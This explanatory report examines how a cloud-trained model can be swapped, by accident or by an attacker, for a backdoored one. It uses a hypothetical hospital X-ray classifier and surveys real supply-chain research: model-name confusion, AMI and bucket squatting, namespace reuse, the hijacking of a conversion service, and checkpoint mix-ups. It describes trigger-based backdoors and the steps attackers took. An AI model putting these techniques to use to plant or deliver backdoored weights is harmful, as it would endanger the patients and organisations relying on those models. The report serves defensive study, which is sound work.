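# Accidental replacement of a cloud-trained model by a backdoored one, and the attacks it makes possible

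## What is this threat?

Mistaken substitution, in machine learning, is the accidental replacement of the intended model by another. It becomes a security threat if the wrong model contains a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular pattern, word or condition (the trigger). *AI Cybersecurity Challenges* (2020), a catalogue of threats to artificial intelligence by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, includes this combination and gives cloud providers as an example of who might make the mistake.

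In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants software that detects signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. It has thousands of labelled images but no computers fit for training, so it uploads the images to a cloud provider and trains a model there. After training, an engineer at the provider picks up the wrong file by mistake, and the hospital receives a different X-ray classifier that somebody tampered with months earlier. This classifier does about as well on ordinary X-rays as the hospital's own model would have done, but it labels any X-ray with a small white square in one corner as healthy, even if the lungs show pneumonia. The hospital doesn't know about the square, and the person who tampered with the classifier may never have heard of the hospital.

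### Weights, checkpoints, registries and backdoors

This kind of mix-up is possible because a trained model is, in practice, a set of files. Training adjusts a long list of numbers, called weights, until the model's answers on the example images are close to the correct ones. The weights then determine how the model behaves. Training software usually saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way so that a crash does not wipe out the whole run, and one project can leave behind dozens of them. Finished models often go into a model registry, a store from which people and programs fetch a model by name and version (a public registry is also called a hub). Two classifiers of the same design have the same number of weights, arranged in the same way, so a program that loads one will generally load the other without an error.

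A backdoor is also stored in the weights, usually because someone tampered with the training data. In ENISA's example, an attacker adds an image with a certain pixel pattern and the label "policeman" to the training data of a surveillance camera's image classifier. Once the classifier is in service, the attacker can carry a gun past the camera without setting off an alarm by wearing a T-shirt with that pattern.

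The attack in that story is targeted because the attacker wants one particular wrong answer. In an untargeted attack, which ENISA calls "non-targeted", any wrong or useless answer will do. The attack would be untargeted if the white square made the hospital's classifier return a random diagnosis instead of "healthy".

### The ENISA entry

ENISA's report describes 74 threats in eight categories, ranging from nefarious activity to natural disasters. For each threat, Annex B gives a short description, the security properties at risk and the assets affected. The replacement of a model by a backdoored one is listed twice as "Online system manipulation", an odd label, since nothing in the description requires the model to be online.

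Under nefarious activity, the threat is "model replacement by a malicious backdoored model" for use in a targeted or non-targeted attack, and actors such as cloud providers can exploit it during processes such as model training or transfer. Under unintentional damage, the threat is "model replacement by a backdoored model by mistake". The types of attack, actors and processes are the same, but the replacement can result from the cloud provider's "unintended actions".

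In the second entry, the provider no longer exploits the replacement but causes it by mistake, and the adjective "malicious" is gone. The entry still describes an attack, so there must be an attacker, though it never mentions one.

ENISA explains that some threats appear in more than one category because they can occur both as unintended damage and as nefarious activity. The agency defines unintentional damage as unintentional actions that cause "destruction, harm, or injury of property or persons" and result in "a failure or reduction in usefulness". The hospital's case meets this definition only in part. The engineer's action was unintentional, but the classifier is about as useful as the one the hospital ordered until an X-ray with a white square arrives, and somebody probably sent that X-ray deliberately. The harm therefore comes from an accident and a deliberate act together, so it does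 not fit well in a scheme that files each threat under one heading or the other.

The entry gives no example, no account of how the mistake might happen and no estimate of how likely it is. This is partly because ENISA covers threats to cloud infrastructure only briefly and refers readers to its other threat reports. It also leaves most of the work on vulnerabilities for later because, it says, they depend on the particular use.

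### Neighbouring entries

Two other entries come close enough to cause confusion, and both appear only under nefarious activity.

| Entry | Category | What happens | Properties at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online system manipulation | Nefarious activity | A malicious backdoored model replaces the intended one | Confidentiality, integrity |
| Online system manipulation | Unintentional damage | A backdoored model replaces the intended one by mistake | Confidentiality, integrity |
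| Model poisoning | Nefarious activity | A poisoned file replaces a legitimate model file entirely | Integrity, availability |
| Model backdoors | Nefarious activity | A third party supplies a pre-trained model, and the model that results may have a backdoor | Confidentiality, integrity, availability |

"Model poisoning" is nearly the same event as the deliberate version of "Online system manipulation". In both, one whole model replaces another. They differ mostly in the cloud provider's role. In "Model poisoning" an attacker exploits the provider's weaknesses, whereas the other entry lists cloud providers among the possible attackers. A poisoned model may also have no trigger and simply perform badly, but ENISA does not distinguish between poisoned models with and without triggers.

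The "Model backdoors" entry covers cases where an organisation without enough data or computing power builds on someone else's ready-made model, which the report calls a "Teacher" model. It would apply if the hospital had chosen to start from a public X-ray model and that model had been bad from the beginning. Nothing would have been swapped, because the hospital would have received the model it asked for.

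"Online system manipulation" is the only entry in ENISA's list in which one whole model accidentally replaces another. Other entries cover different accidents. "Misconfiguration or mishandling of AI system" covers developers who expose data or models by mistake, and "ML Model Performance Degradation" includes corruption after a system crash.

### Which security properties are at stake?

Security specialists usually classify harm by whether it affects confidentiality (keeping secrets secret), integrity (preventing improper changes) or availability (keeping the system usable when people need it). ENISA lists confidentiality and integrity, but not availability, for both versions of "Online system manipulation". This omission is puzzling because an untargeted attack can make a model useless.

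ENISA's omission of availability looks more like inconsistency than policy. The agency could be treating useless output as an integrity problem, since its entry on "ML Model integrity manipulation" covers models that return constant values or something like random noise, and lists only integrity. But another entry, "White-box, targeted or non-targeted", covers inputs misclassified into a class the attacker chooses or into any wrong class, and lists both integrity and availability.

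Whether this threat affects availability also depends on how the term is defined. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a taxonomy from Microsoft and Harvard, defines it as an assurance that authorised parties can access the system. A model that returns nonsense is still accessible, and this taxonomy too lists confidentiality and integrity, but not availability, for backdoors. *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) counts a model as available only if it computes useful outputs that users can clearly tell from random noise. The second definition is the sensible one for the hospital, so availability belongs on the list. A classifier that guesses is no more useful than one that is switched off, and may be worse, because people go on trusting it.

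Both papers define integrity as protection against changes by people without the right to make them. The engineer who copied the wrong file may have had every right to write to the hospital's storage, in which case the swap was not an unauthorised change. Mauri and Damiani's definition of authenticity fits the accident better, because it requires that the output a model delivers verifiably come from that model. The hospital's diagnoses would fail that test from the first day, even if no attacker ever turned up.

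### What does "transfer" mean?

Both versions of the entry place the replacement "during Processes like model training or transfer". Training is clear enough. Transfer could mean two things.

ENISA calls one category of assets "Processes", and the only process in it with "transfer" in its name is "Model adaptation – transfer learning / Model deployment". Transfer learning means training a new model from the weights of an existing one, commonly because the organisation has too little data to start from scratch. Deployment makes a trained model available to its users. On this reading, the provider might start the hospital's training from the wrong base model, or put the wrong finished model into service.

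In ordinary usage, though, model transfer means moving a model's files between stores, accounts, formats or servers. ENISA uses "transfer" in this sense for data. Two of its threats concern the "data transfer process" for data sets in third-party storage, and its entry on weak encryption mentions data transfers alongside storage and processing. ENISA's table of actors doesn't support the transfer learning reading either, since it links cloud providers to data ingestion, training and tuning, and assigns transfer learning to a separate actor, the model provider. The capital letter makes it somewhat more likely that the drafters meant transfer learning, but moving files can also go wrong in a cloud, so this report treats both as part of the threat.

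### An error, a backdoor and an exploiter

The threat has three ingredients, and they can come from people who never meet.

The provider or its software makes the error. On its own, it is an ordinary operational fault that leaves the hospital with the wrong model, which may be worse than the right one or just different. Most such errors would presumably have no further consequences.

The backdoor existed before the accidental replacement. Someone may have built it in on purpose, perhaps to target a different victim, or the model may have picked it up from poisoned training data without anyone at the provider knowing. Either way, it does nothing until the trigger appears.

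An attack then requires someone who knows the trigger and can present it to this particular classifier. In the hospital's case, that means getting a marked X-ray into the queue. A trigger might also appear by chance, if a radiographer's label happened to cover the same corner of the film. The harm to the patient would be the same, but this would be a malfunction rather than an attack.

An attacker can deliberately encourage an accidental replacement, for example by giving the backdoored file an inviting name and leaving it where a hurried engineer will find it. This still counts as mistaken substitution because the engineer means no harm. If a provider's employee installs the file knowing what it contains, the replacement counts as nefarious activity.

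This combination of accident and attack is also hard to place in other classifications. Siva Kumar and colleagues divide failures into intentional ones, which an active adversary causes, and unintentional ones, in which a system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Backdoors are among their eleven intentional failures, but none of their six unintentional failures is the installation of the wrong model. In their STRIDE-AI method, Mauri and Damiani start with each asset and consider what could go wrong with it, and they accept that a failure can come from the system's design as well as from an adversary. Their approach can accommodate accidents more easily, but their tables list the replacement of a legitimate model file by a poisoned one only as an attack, which they consider more likely in the cloud.

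ENISA's next list of threats, in *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* (2021), builds on the earlier catalogue but omits "Online system manipulation". It has six threats and seven sub-threats, and divides the old entry between two categories. Inserting a backdoor now falls under "Poisoning", which requires an attacker who alters the data or the model. One of the vulnerabilities behind poisoning is the use of unsafe models, for instance in transfer learning. The mistake falls under "Human error", a sub-threat of failure or malfunction that can occur at any stage of a model's life. ENISA names two weaknesses that underlie human error, poor management of access rights and a lack of documentation. Both could plausibly have contributed to the engineer's mistake on the night shift.

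## How can the wrong model get in during cloud training?

Suppose the hospital builds its X-ray classifier on a public image model instead of training one from scratch. To start the cloud training job, it gives the provider the name of that model's weights (the base weights), the name of a software image (a ready-made copy of an operating system with the training software installed), and the location of its labelled X-rays. The provider's system fetches all three and runs the job, saving checkpoints periodically. If a machine fails, the system restarts the job from a checkpoint. When training ends, it puts the final model in the hospital's storage.

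At each of these steps, software uses a name or location to find a file, and it can find the wrong one. The dataset is the least worrying here because a mix-up wouldn't bring in somebody else's model, although training on the wrong X-rays would give the hospital a bad model, and poisoned X-rays could give it a backdoor.

The research literature covers attacks more than accidents. For example, *Securing Machine Learning in the Cloud* (Qayyum, Ijaz and colleagues, 2020) reviewed work on cloud-hosted models but included only articles on attacks or defences, 31 in total. Much of the evidence on accidental replacements comes from security companies that staged one to see whether it would work.

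### Fetching the base weights

The simplest mistake is to ask for the wrong model. Public models have names that differ by a digit or a suffix, and people get them wrong. In *Llama-3.2-8b used in the course and lab*, a question on an online course's forum, a learner couldn't find "llama-3.2-8b" among Meta's published models and wondered whether the name was a typo for 3.1 or 3. The learner found something similar under another user's account, which an engineer in a hurry might have used instead.

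Attackers count on people mistaking one model for another. On 7 May 2026, someone put a copy of an OpenAI release called "privacy-filter" on Hugging Face, a large public hub, under the account name "Open-OSS". According to Hive Security (2026), a security blog, its description matched OpenAI's word for word, and within 18 hours it was the top trending model, with over 244,000 downloads. The danger came from a program in the download that stole data from Windows machines, not from the weights, but anyone who took the copy for OpenAI's model had made the kind of mistake that accidental replacement requires.

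If the hospital's job starts from the wrong base weights, it still trains on the hospital's own X-rays and may produce a decent classifier. A backdoor in the base weights may or may not survive that training.

A loader can also load the wrong base weights when everyone has typed the right name. *Loading models* explains that a single function in Hugging Face's software loads weights from either the hub or a local folder. A model's address on the hub consists of an account name, a slash and a model name, and a local path such as `checkpoints/xray-base` has the same form. If that folder exists on the machine, the function loads the weights in it. If it doesn't, the function downloads "xray-base" from the hub account "checkpoints", if that model exists.

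In Checkmarx's *AI Model Confusion*, researchers at a software security company turned this fallback into an attack, which they named "model confusion". Several conditions have to hold:

- The local folder is missing or in a different place.
- The path has exactly two parts and doesn't begin with "/" or "./", either of which would restrict the search to the local machine.
- Nobody has switched on the setting that allows local files only.
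- The attacker owns the hub account with the same name as the folder.

Programmers give folders predictable names, which makes the last condition easier to meet than it sounds. The account name "checkpoints" was still free when the researchers looked, so they registered it to keep attackers from using it. They found "checkpoints" used as a folder name in sample code published by a Fortune 500 company, and "outputs" in code from a Fortune 100 company. The Fortune 500 company's sample referred to a fine-tuned model that the company hadn't included, so anyone who ran it as published would have triggered the fallback.

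Checkmarx's work was a demonstration, and its researchers found no malicious use of the fallback. However, strangers already owned several risky account names, including "pretrained", "output" and "tmp", for unknown reasons. The company behind the sample corrected it within a day, and Hugging Face, which Checkmarx first contacted in October 2025, suggested further precautions. The fallback is part of how the function works, so each organisation has to protect its own code, for instance by adding "./" to the path.

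The demonstration made the victim's computer run the attacker's program, which is possible only if the code allows the loader to run software that comes with a model. Without that permission, the loader still accepts the stranger's weights, and this outcome is the relevant one for the hospital and much harder to notice. A script could work for months on an engineer's workstation, where the folder exists, and then fetch a stranger's model the first time it runs on a cloud machine without that folder. The stranger's model may not need the same design as the missing one, because Hugging Face's general-purpose loader selects the design from a configuration file that comes with the weights.

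### Fetching the software image

The software image deserves as much suspicion as the weights because it contains the programs that load, train and save the model, and sometimes a set of weights. Whoever controls the image can make the training job output any model they choose.

Amazon's cloud service, AWS, gives each new release of a machine image a different identifier, so many scripts search the catalogue for a name pattern and take the newest match. Anyone can publish an image in that catalogue. Unless the script restricts its search to a particular owner, such as Amazon itself, it will take the newest image with a matching name, no matter who published it.

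Datadog Security Labs' *whoAMI* (2025) describes two tests of this flaw by researchers at the cloud-monitoring company. In the first, they built an image containing remote-control software, shared it privately with a second account of their own, and got that account to run it. AWS then agreed to a test on its own systems. The researchers published two exact copies of official Amazon Linux images, with names that began like the official ones. Tens of thousands of log events soon indicated that systems inside AWS were fetching the copies.

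This is the closest documented case to ENISA's scenario. A cloud provider's own systems fetched a stranger's image instead of the official one, though nobody at the provider intended harm. The image contained an operating system rather than a model, and the copies were harmless. AWS fixed the fault three days after the researchers reported it in September 2024. It later said that the affected systems were not in production and had no access to customer data, and that it had found no sign of anyone but the researchers using the technique.

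Customers made the same mistake. Datadog Security Labs estimated that about 1 per cent of the organisations it monitored were affected, and that the flaw probably reached thousands of AWS accounts. AWS repaired its own systems, but this did not fix customers' scripts. In December 2024 AWS introduced a setting that accepts images only from approved owners, but customers have to turn it on. Terraform's makers, whose popular tool sets up cloud machines, added a warning for searches that omit the owner and planned to make it an error.

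Nobody in this study replaced a machine learning model. An attacker who used the flaw against the hospital's job could easily do so, since the image would control the machine running the job. But that attacker could also steal the X-rays or sabotage the training directly.

### Restarting after a failure

Large training jobs fail often. Training Llama 3 405B, a language model from Meta, on about 16,000 processors involved 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to sam.onl (2026), a talk on large training runs. Automated systems handled 99 per cent of the recoveries.

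The hospital's classifier needs far fewer machines and should fail far less often, but shared clusters also interrupt healthy jobs to make room for others. *Revisiting reliability in large scale machine learning research clusters*, a paper from Meta, describes research clusters where users submit more than 11,000 jobs a day and the scheduler may interrupt any job that has run for two hours. After a failure, the platform restarts jobs on healthy machines, but the training program has to resume from the right checkpoint. A job can therefore continue from the wrong weights even if the provider does its part correctly.

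Training programs commonly choose which checkpoint to load by a simple rule. *Failing to automatically load checkpoints*, a help page from the AI chip maker Cerebras, explains that if the user names no checkpoint, the software looks through the job's folder and loads the file with the highest step number. (A step is one round of adjustments to the weights.) The software goes by the filename, regardless of which run wrote the file. Carron's *Resume from last checkpoint by default if exists in output_folder* added a similar default to mednet, a package from the medical AI group at the Idiap research institute.

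Other programs keep a small pointer file, often called "latest", that records which checkpoint to use. NVIDIA's *Checkpointing in NeMo AutoModel* describes software that, when saving in the background, marks the new checkpoint as unfinished until the next save or a clean shutdown. If a job crashes before that point, it resumes from the previous checkpoint. This protects against half-written files, but it wouldn't necessarily help if another run had changed the pointer.

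#### Two runs in one folder

Suppose the hospital's job shares its checkpoint folder with another run because two engineers copied the same template script and neither changed the output folder. The other run is training an X-ray classifier of the same design, but it started from a public model with an undetected backdoor. Both runs save a checkpoint every hour, but the other run is twice as fast, so it saves every 2,000 steps while the hospital's saves every 1,000.

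| Time | Event | Checkpoint named in "latest" | Highest-numbered checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:00 | Hospital's run saves step 6,000 | Hospital's, step 6,000 | Other run's, step 16,000 |
| 01:30 | Other run saves step 18,000 | Other run's, step 18,000 | Other run's, step 18,000 |
| 02:00 | Hospital's run saves step 7,000 | Hospital's, step 7,000 | Other run's, step 18,000 |
| 02:20 | Hospital's run crashes | Hospital's, step 7,000 | Other run's, step 18,000 |
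| 02:30 | Other run saves step 20,000 and ends | Other run's, step 20,000 | Other run's, step 20,000 |
| 02:40 | Hospital's job restarts | Other run's, step 20,000 | Other run's, step 20,000 |

A program that picks the checkpoint with the highest number would have loaded the other run's weights no matter when the hospital's job restarted that night. With a pointer file, the outcome depends on how long the job waits in the queue. If a machine had been free at 02:25, the job would have resumed from its own checkpoint. But it had to wait until 02:40, and by then the other run had moved the pointer, so the job loaded the other run's weights without an error.

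The result depends on how many training steps the hospital requested. If it requested 20,000 and the software restores the step count along with the weights, the job has no steps left to run, so it ends at once and delivers the other run's model unchanged, including the backdoor. The main clue is that the job finished about 13 hours early. If the hospital requested 30,000 steps, the job trains the other run's weights on the hospital's X-rays for another 10,000 steps, and the final model combines training from both projects.

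Reusing filenames can increase the risk. The other run had also saved a step-6,000 checkpoint under the same name earlier in the night, and the hospital's run overwrote it at 01:00. If the other run had saved last, even an engineer who typed the exact filename would have got the wrong weights.

This accident is more likely within one team, or inside a service where the provider runs the jobs, than between two customers with separate accounts. But shared disks are common. For example, BLOOM, a language model trained in 2022, used a disk system shared with other users, according to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*. Sharing a disk is harmless as long as each run has its own folder.

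#### Would anyone see it happen?

Engineers can spot some bad restarts by watching the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are and should fall during training. In Lightrun's *Checkpoint loading not working correctly*, a copy of a bug report about the language model software GPT-NeoX, the loss jumped from about 4 to 8 after a restart, as if the program had loaded no weights. The hospital's loss might well fall instead, because the other classifier has had more training on similar images, and an engineer could mistake the drop for progress.

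Mismatched files can also stop a job. In *Problem with bloom-1b7 finetuning*, a forum discussion, a user wanted to continue training a small BLOOM model on one machine, but the program would not start because it required a different number of checkpoint files. The user got it running by deleting the "latest" file, then had to ask whether it was training the existing model or a new one from scratch. The mismatch had prevented a bad load, but after the workaround it was unclear which weights the running job had started from.

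The best-known public record of a large training job is the 114-page logbook for OPT-175B, a language model that Meta trained on rented machines in Microsoft's cloud in late 2021, according to *OPT-175B*, a set of notes on the model. *Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a university course text, quotes some of the logbook's entries and gives the figures from Meta's paper: at least 35 manual restarts in two months and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. The quoted entries concern dead machines and requeued jobs, not wrong checkpoints, but they give a sense of the pressure on the people restarting the jobs, since idle machines cost $2,500 an hour.

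Public evidence of a training run resuming from a stranger's checkpoint is hard to find. This error may be rare, or it may go unreported because teams that notice it just restart the job and other teams never notice it.

### Other customers on the same system

Customers of a cloud service normally can't reach each other's folders, and the hospital relies on that separation. Wiz's *SAPwned* describes a case in which it failed. SAP AI Core is a service on which businesses train and run models. In 2024, researchers at Wiz, a cloud security company, opened an ordinary customer account there and started a training job. These jobs run the customer's own code by design, so the researchers could run code on the service without exploiting a flaw.

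A network filter limited which parts of the system the researchers' job could reach. SAP's checks blocked most dangerous settings but missed two, which let the job run under the filter's own identity, which was exempt from the filter's rules. On the internal network, the researchers found six file stores that required no password and held code and training data in folders labelled by customer. Another internal service, which also required no login, gave them keys that let them change the software images in SAP's stores. They used the same service to make themselves administrators of the whole cluster, which would have let them interfere with other customers' jobs and models.

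This was a demonstration too, and according to Wiz it compromised no customer data. SAP made its first repairs in February 2024, three weeks after the report. The researchers got around them with two new flaws, and SAP had fixed everything by 15 May.

The study is weaker evidence for accidents than for attacks. An ordinary job stayed behind the filter, so a mistyped path in the hospital's script wouldn't have reached another customer's folder. Getting past the filter took skilled people who were trying to break in. If an attacker had used the stolen keys to alter one of SAP's images, SAP's systems would have fetched the correct image, but with altered contents. That falls under ENISA's category of nefarious activity. The passwordless file stores are still worrying, because only one barrier separated every customer's files from everyone else's jobs.

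### Returning the final model

When training ends, a person or a program has to choose which checkpoint to deliver. NVIDIA's software keeps one pointer to the latest checkpoint and another to the one that did best on validation data (examples held back from training). These can be different files. Delivering the wrong one would usually be a small mistake, because both come from the hospital's own run.

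People who downloaded some of Meta's OPT models may have accidentally been given the wrong weights by the official source. On Hugging Face, the latest change to *opt-30b / pytorch_model-00001-of-00007.bin* has the note "correct checkpoints" and a link to a correction in Meta's code. The file contains part of the weights of a smaller relative of OPT-175B. A scan history by Protect AI, a security company, lists the same note for an even smaller model in the family. The note suggests that the earlier files were wrong in some way and that somebody replaced them. The cause is not stated, and there is no reason to suspect a backdoor.

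The final model then goes into storage, and a registry entry records its name, version and location. *Becoming the trainer*, by Hawkins of IBM's security-testing team X-Force Red, describes how an attacker can alter the stored model without changing the entry. In one scenario, an attacker with a customer's stolen AWS keys looks up a model in SageMaker, Amazon's machine learning service, downloads its files, alters them and uploads them to the same location. The keys need permission to change files in storage but only to read SageMaker. Because the registry entry still points to that location, the next person to deploy the model by name gets the altered version.

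In a second scenario, the attacker does the same in Microsoft's Azure ML, using an access token obtained by tricking a data scientist. In both, the altered file runs the attacker's commands when the service loads it, so the attack doesn't depend on the model's answers. Hawkins and his colleagues have carried out such attacks for clients. The attacks rely on valid credentials, not a flaw in either product, so he recommends precautions instead of a patch: tighter access to storage, logs that reveal a download followed by a replacement, and checks that a model's files haven't changed.

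The arrangement these attacks exploit also allows accidental replacement. Any engineer or clean-up script with the same storage permissions could overwrite the hospital's file with another model by mistake. The registry would still list the hospital's classifier under the right name and version, even though the listed location now held a different model.

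## How can the wrong model get in when a model is moved, stored or served?

Once the hospital's X-ray classifier is in storage, its files still have to reach a server that can answer requests. An engineer exports the chosen checkpoint without the data needed only for training, and a conversion program rewrites it in a format the serving software can read. The engineer then uploads the result, which for a large model is several files plus an index of which weights each file contains. A registry entry gives the model a name and version. The provider may also copy the model into a catalogue from which other customers can deploy it. Each server keeps a local copy, called a cache, to avoid downloading the files again, and a load balancer sends each incoming X-ray to one of the servers.

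At each step, people and programs use a name, address or rule to find the model, and it can lead them to different content.

| Step | What identifies the model | How it can lead to the wrong content |
|---|---|---|
| Export | A checkpoint's filename | An engineer picks another run's checkpoint |
| Conversion | The model's name on a hub | The converter returns a different model |
| Upload | A storage address and a list of files | The address belongs to a stranger, or the files come from different models |
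| Registry | A version number or a label such as "production" | Someone moves the label or overwrites the files |
| Catalogue | The model's name on another company's hub | The account changes hands |
| Cache | A name the server has used before | The server keeps an old copy after the original changes |
| Serving | A rule for choosing a server | The rule picks a server with another model or the wrong settings |

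Caches make these mistakes harder to trace. If someone overwrites the stored classifier, servers with a cached copy may keep using the right model until they restart, so the wrong model can appear days later and on one server at a time. A cache can also keep the wrong model in use after an engineer corrects the stored file.

### Converting the files

Many model files use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file can contain commands that run as soon as a program loads it. Hugging Face developed a safer format, Safetensors, which holds only weights, and set up a service to convert existing models. Anyone can enter the name of any public model. The service then converts the files, and an official account called SFconvertbot proposes the converted version to the model's owner.

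HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (February 2024) describes how researchers at HiddenLayer, an AI security company, got into Hugging Face's conversion service. The service had to load each pickle file to convert it, so any commands in the file ran on the service's own machine. The researchers hid a command in a copy of AlexNet, an older image classifier. At first the converter blocked them, because it rejected any result whose size differed from the original's by more than 1 per cent. But the hidden command ran before the size check, so they used it to switch the check off.

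On the live service, researchers got SFconvertbot to propose a model converted from a malicious file and got the service's machine to contact a server they controlled. They could then have stolen the bot's access token and proposed changes to any model on the hub in the bot's name. They say they did not take the token.

They also tested whether one malicious file could affect other people's models. They built an imitation of the service on Hugging Face's platform, altered it through a single request, and found that the change persisted after they reloaded the page. An attacker could therefore have modified the real service to replace or backdoor every model submitted afterwards. An owner who asked for a safer copy of a model would have received a tampered one from an official account and installed it in good faith.

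Owners trusted the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions by the time of the study. The owners of one Google image model, which had more than 3.8 million downloads in the previous month, had accepted a proposal from the bot and from nobody else. HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in that model, but asked whether someone had already exploited the service. Owners could not easily have detected tampering, because nobody can review millions of weights by eye. Comparing the files byte for byte doesn't help, since conversion changes the file even when the weights stay the same. Someone would have to load both versions and compare the weights.

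Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the Safetensors software, had listed the conversion tool as vulnerable to this kind of attack nearly a year earlier. HiddenLayer warned Hugging Face before publishing so that the company could close the service or add safeguards, but did not report which, if either, Hugging Face did.

### Uploading to a stranger's storage

*Pickle in the Middle* (Hadad, 2026) describes a similar flaw in how Google handled uploads to Vertex AI, its machine learning platform. Hadad found it at Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. When a customer uploads a model, Google's software copies the files to a storage area called a bucket, and Vertex AI reads them from there. If the customer didn't specify a bucket, the software generated a name from the customer's project ID and region. It then checked whether a bucket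 with that name existed, but not who owned it.

No two buckets in Google's cloud can have the same name. An attacker who knew a customer's project ID, which is often public, could create a bucket with the name the customer's software expected and open it to other Google Cloud users. The software would then upload the model to the attacker's bucket without warning. This worked only if the customer had not already created the default bucket for that region.

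In Hadad's demonstration, a program in the attacker's account detected the new model 0.8 seconds after the upload and replaced it within another 0.6 seconds. Vertex AI read the replacement about a second later. The customer then deployed the model with the usual commands and saw nothing wrong, although the file had grown from 601 bytes to 2,945. When the server loaded the file, it ran commands that sent the server's access credentials to Hadad.

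He reported the flaw on 5 March 2026. Google added a random ending to the bucket names on 31 March and an ownership check on 15 April. Customers have to update their copy of the software to get both changes. Unit 42 saw no sign that anyone had used the technique in a real attack, according to The Hacker News (2026).

This fits the ordinary meaning of "model transfer" well, since one model leaves the customer and a different one reaches the server. Google's part in it was also an unintentional software error. But the replacement itself was deliberate, and an accidental version is hard to imagine, because nobody creates a bucket with another customer's project ID in its name by chance.

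The short time window would matter less to a patient attacker who wanted to plant a backdoor in the weights. Unlike a file that runs commands, which works against any customer, a backdoored X-ray classifier has to pass for the hospital's own. But the attacker's program received a copy of the original model, so it could have let the first upload through unchanged, and the attacker could have used the copy to prepare a backdoored version for the next upload.

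### Reflection 70B

Uploads can also go wrong without an attacker, or their owners can claim that they did. In September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up OthersideAI, released the language model Reflection 70B and claimed that it could compete with the best commercial models. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, found that it did worse than Llama 3.1 70B, the Meta model on which Shumer had supposedly built it. Shumer replied that the upload to Hugging Face had gone wrong (The Decoder, 2024). He said that the public weights were a mix of several models and that his company's internal version did better.

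If an engineer uploads a large model in parts and one part comes from a different model of the same design, the loader may assemble the parts without reporting an error. The combined model will probably perform badly.

Outsiders had no good way to check the explanation. Shumer gave selected people access to a privately hosted model, and Artificial Analysis got better results from it but could not confirm which model it had tested. He then released new weights, which did much worse than the private version. The Decoder reported that users had found evidence that the hosted service sometimes passed their requests to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The commentary *Reflection 70B* recounts other users' claims that the hosted model kept changing and that the public weights came from Llama 3 rather than Llama 3.1. A third upload still fell short of the advertised results.

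Some people accused Shumer of fraud. Nearly a month after the release, VentureBeat reported that Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied training data, had published a post-mortem and materials for testing the model. The Decoder (2024) noted in an update on 5 October that Shumer had conceded the model "didn't achieve the benchmarks originally reported". This concession does not establish whether the first upload was an honest mistake.

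Glaive's corrected release had exactly the same name as a different model. On Hugging Face, a user called leafspark pointed out the new release to mradermacher, another user, who converts models to other formats. Mradermacher already had the other model, could not handle two with the same name, and closed the request. Anyone who had asked for the model by name alone could have received either one.

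Nobody has reported a backdoor in Reflection 70B. But like Artificial Analysis, a hospital that got strange results from a hosted classifier could measure the answers but would have to trust the provider about which model produced them.

### Account names that change hands

A model's name can also come to refer to a different model after everyone has uploaded the right files. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, September 2025), also by Unit 42 researchers, describes how this happens on Hugging Face.

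If a model's owner deletes their account, anyone can then register the account name, which is part of the model's address. The new owner can upload a different model under the old model name, and any program that still downloads from that address will receive the new model.

Whether users notice this depends on what the original owner did. If the owner deleted the account without transferring the model, requests fail until someone takes over the name, so users may notice the outage and look for an alternative. Suppose instead that a company buys the makers of a popular X-ray model, transfers the model to its own account and deletes the old one. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new location, so the hospital's software keeps working and nobody there has a reason to change it. If a stranger later registers the old account name and uploads a model with the old model name,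 the redirect stops and the hospital gets the stranger's model without any outage.

#### The cloud catalogues

Large cloud providers offer Hugging Face models in their own catalogues. In Google's Vertex AI, a customer can deploy one in a few steps, and a green tick marks the models that Google has verified will run there. Saraf and Balassiano looked for models in this catalogue whose owners had deleted their accounts, and found several that still had the tick.

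They registered one of the missing account names and uploaded a model under the original name. The model contained code that opened a remote connection to their machine. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the code ran and gave them control of the model's container, a closed-off space on the server with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud.

They then repeated the test on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, where several models also had missing owners. This time they gained the permissions of the deployed model's endpoint (the service that receives its requests), which gave them initial access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the remote-access code after each demonstration.

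Kaggle, a data science site owned by Google, also listed several vulnerable models. On GitHub, where programmers share code, the researchers found thousands of projects, some of them popular, that referred to models with reusable names. The names were sometimes in places people rarely check, such as default settings and example notebooks. Catalogues that copy from Hugging Face can pass a wrong model on to customers who have never used Hugging Face.

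Saraf and Balassiano told Google about the problem in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue every day for models with missing owners and blocks their deployment. The researchers also contacted Microsoft and Hugging Face but describe no change by either company, and they wrote that the risk still existed.

Google's scan removes most of the risk, though perhaps not all of it. If it checks only for missing accounts, it would miss a name that one person deleted and another registered between scans. Users can protect themselves by requesting a specific version of a model by its unique identifier, which a new upload under the same name won't match, or by keeping their own copy of the files.

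#### How well does this fit ENISA's description?

This case closely matches ENISA's description. A cloud provider offers a model that it believes to be the original, but a malicious one has taken its place during deployment, and nobody at the provider means any harm. The replaced item was a model, which is closer to ENISA's wording than the software image that Amazon's own systems fetched from a stranger in Datadog's test. However, the researchers in this case were testing what a customer would receive, and did not catch a provider making the mistake in its own work.

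An attacker has to register the abandoned name and upload the bad model deliberately, but this still counts as mistaken substitution because the user loads the model by accident.

A larger difference is that the customer chose a public model from a catalogue, whereas the hospital in the running example had the provider train one. Namespace reuse would affect the hospital's classifier only indirectly, for example if the provider downloaded the base weights using a name that its original owner had abandoned.

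Saraf and Balassiano call the remote-access code in their demonstrations a backdoor, but it ran as soon as the server loaded the model, without waiting for a trigger. An attacker could have uploaded weights with a hidden trigger in the same way. That might be worse for the hospital in one respect, because Google's container limited what the remote connection could reach, but no container can stop a classifier from labelling a diseased lung as healthy.

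### Sharing servers with strangers

Companies that host models often run different customers' models on the same machines. Wiz, the security company that got into SAP's service, investigated two of these companies in 2024.

#### Hugging Face

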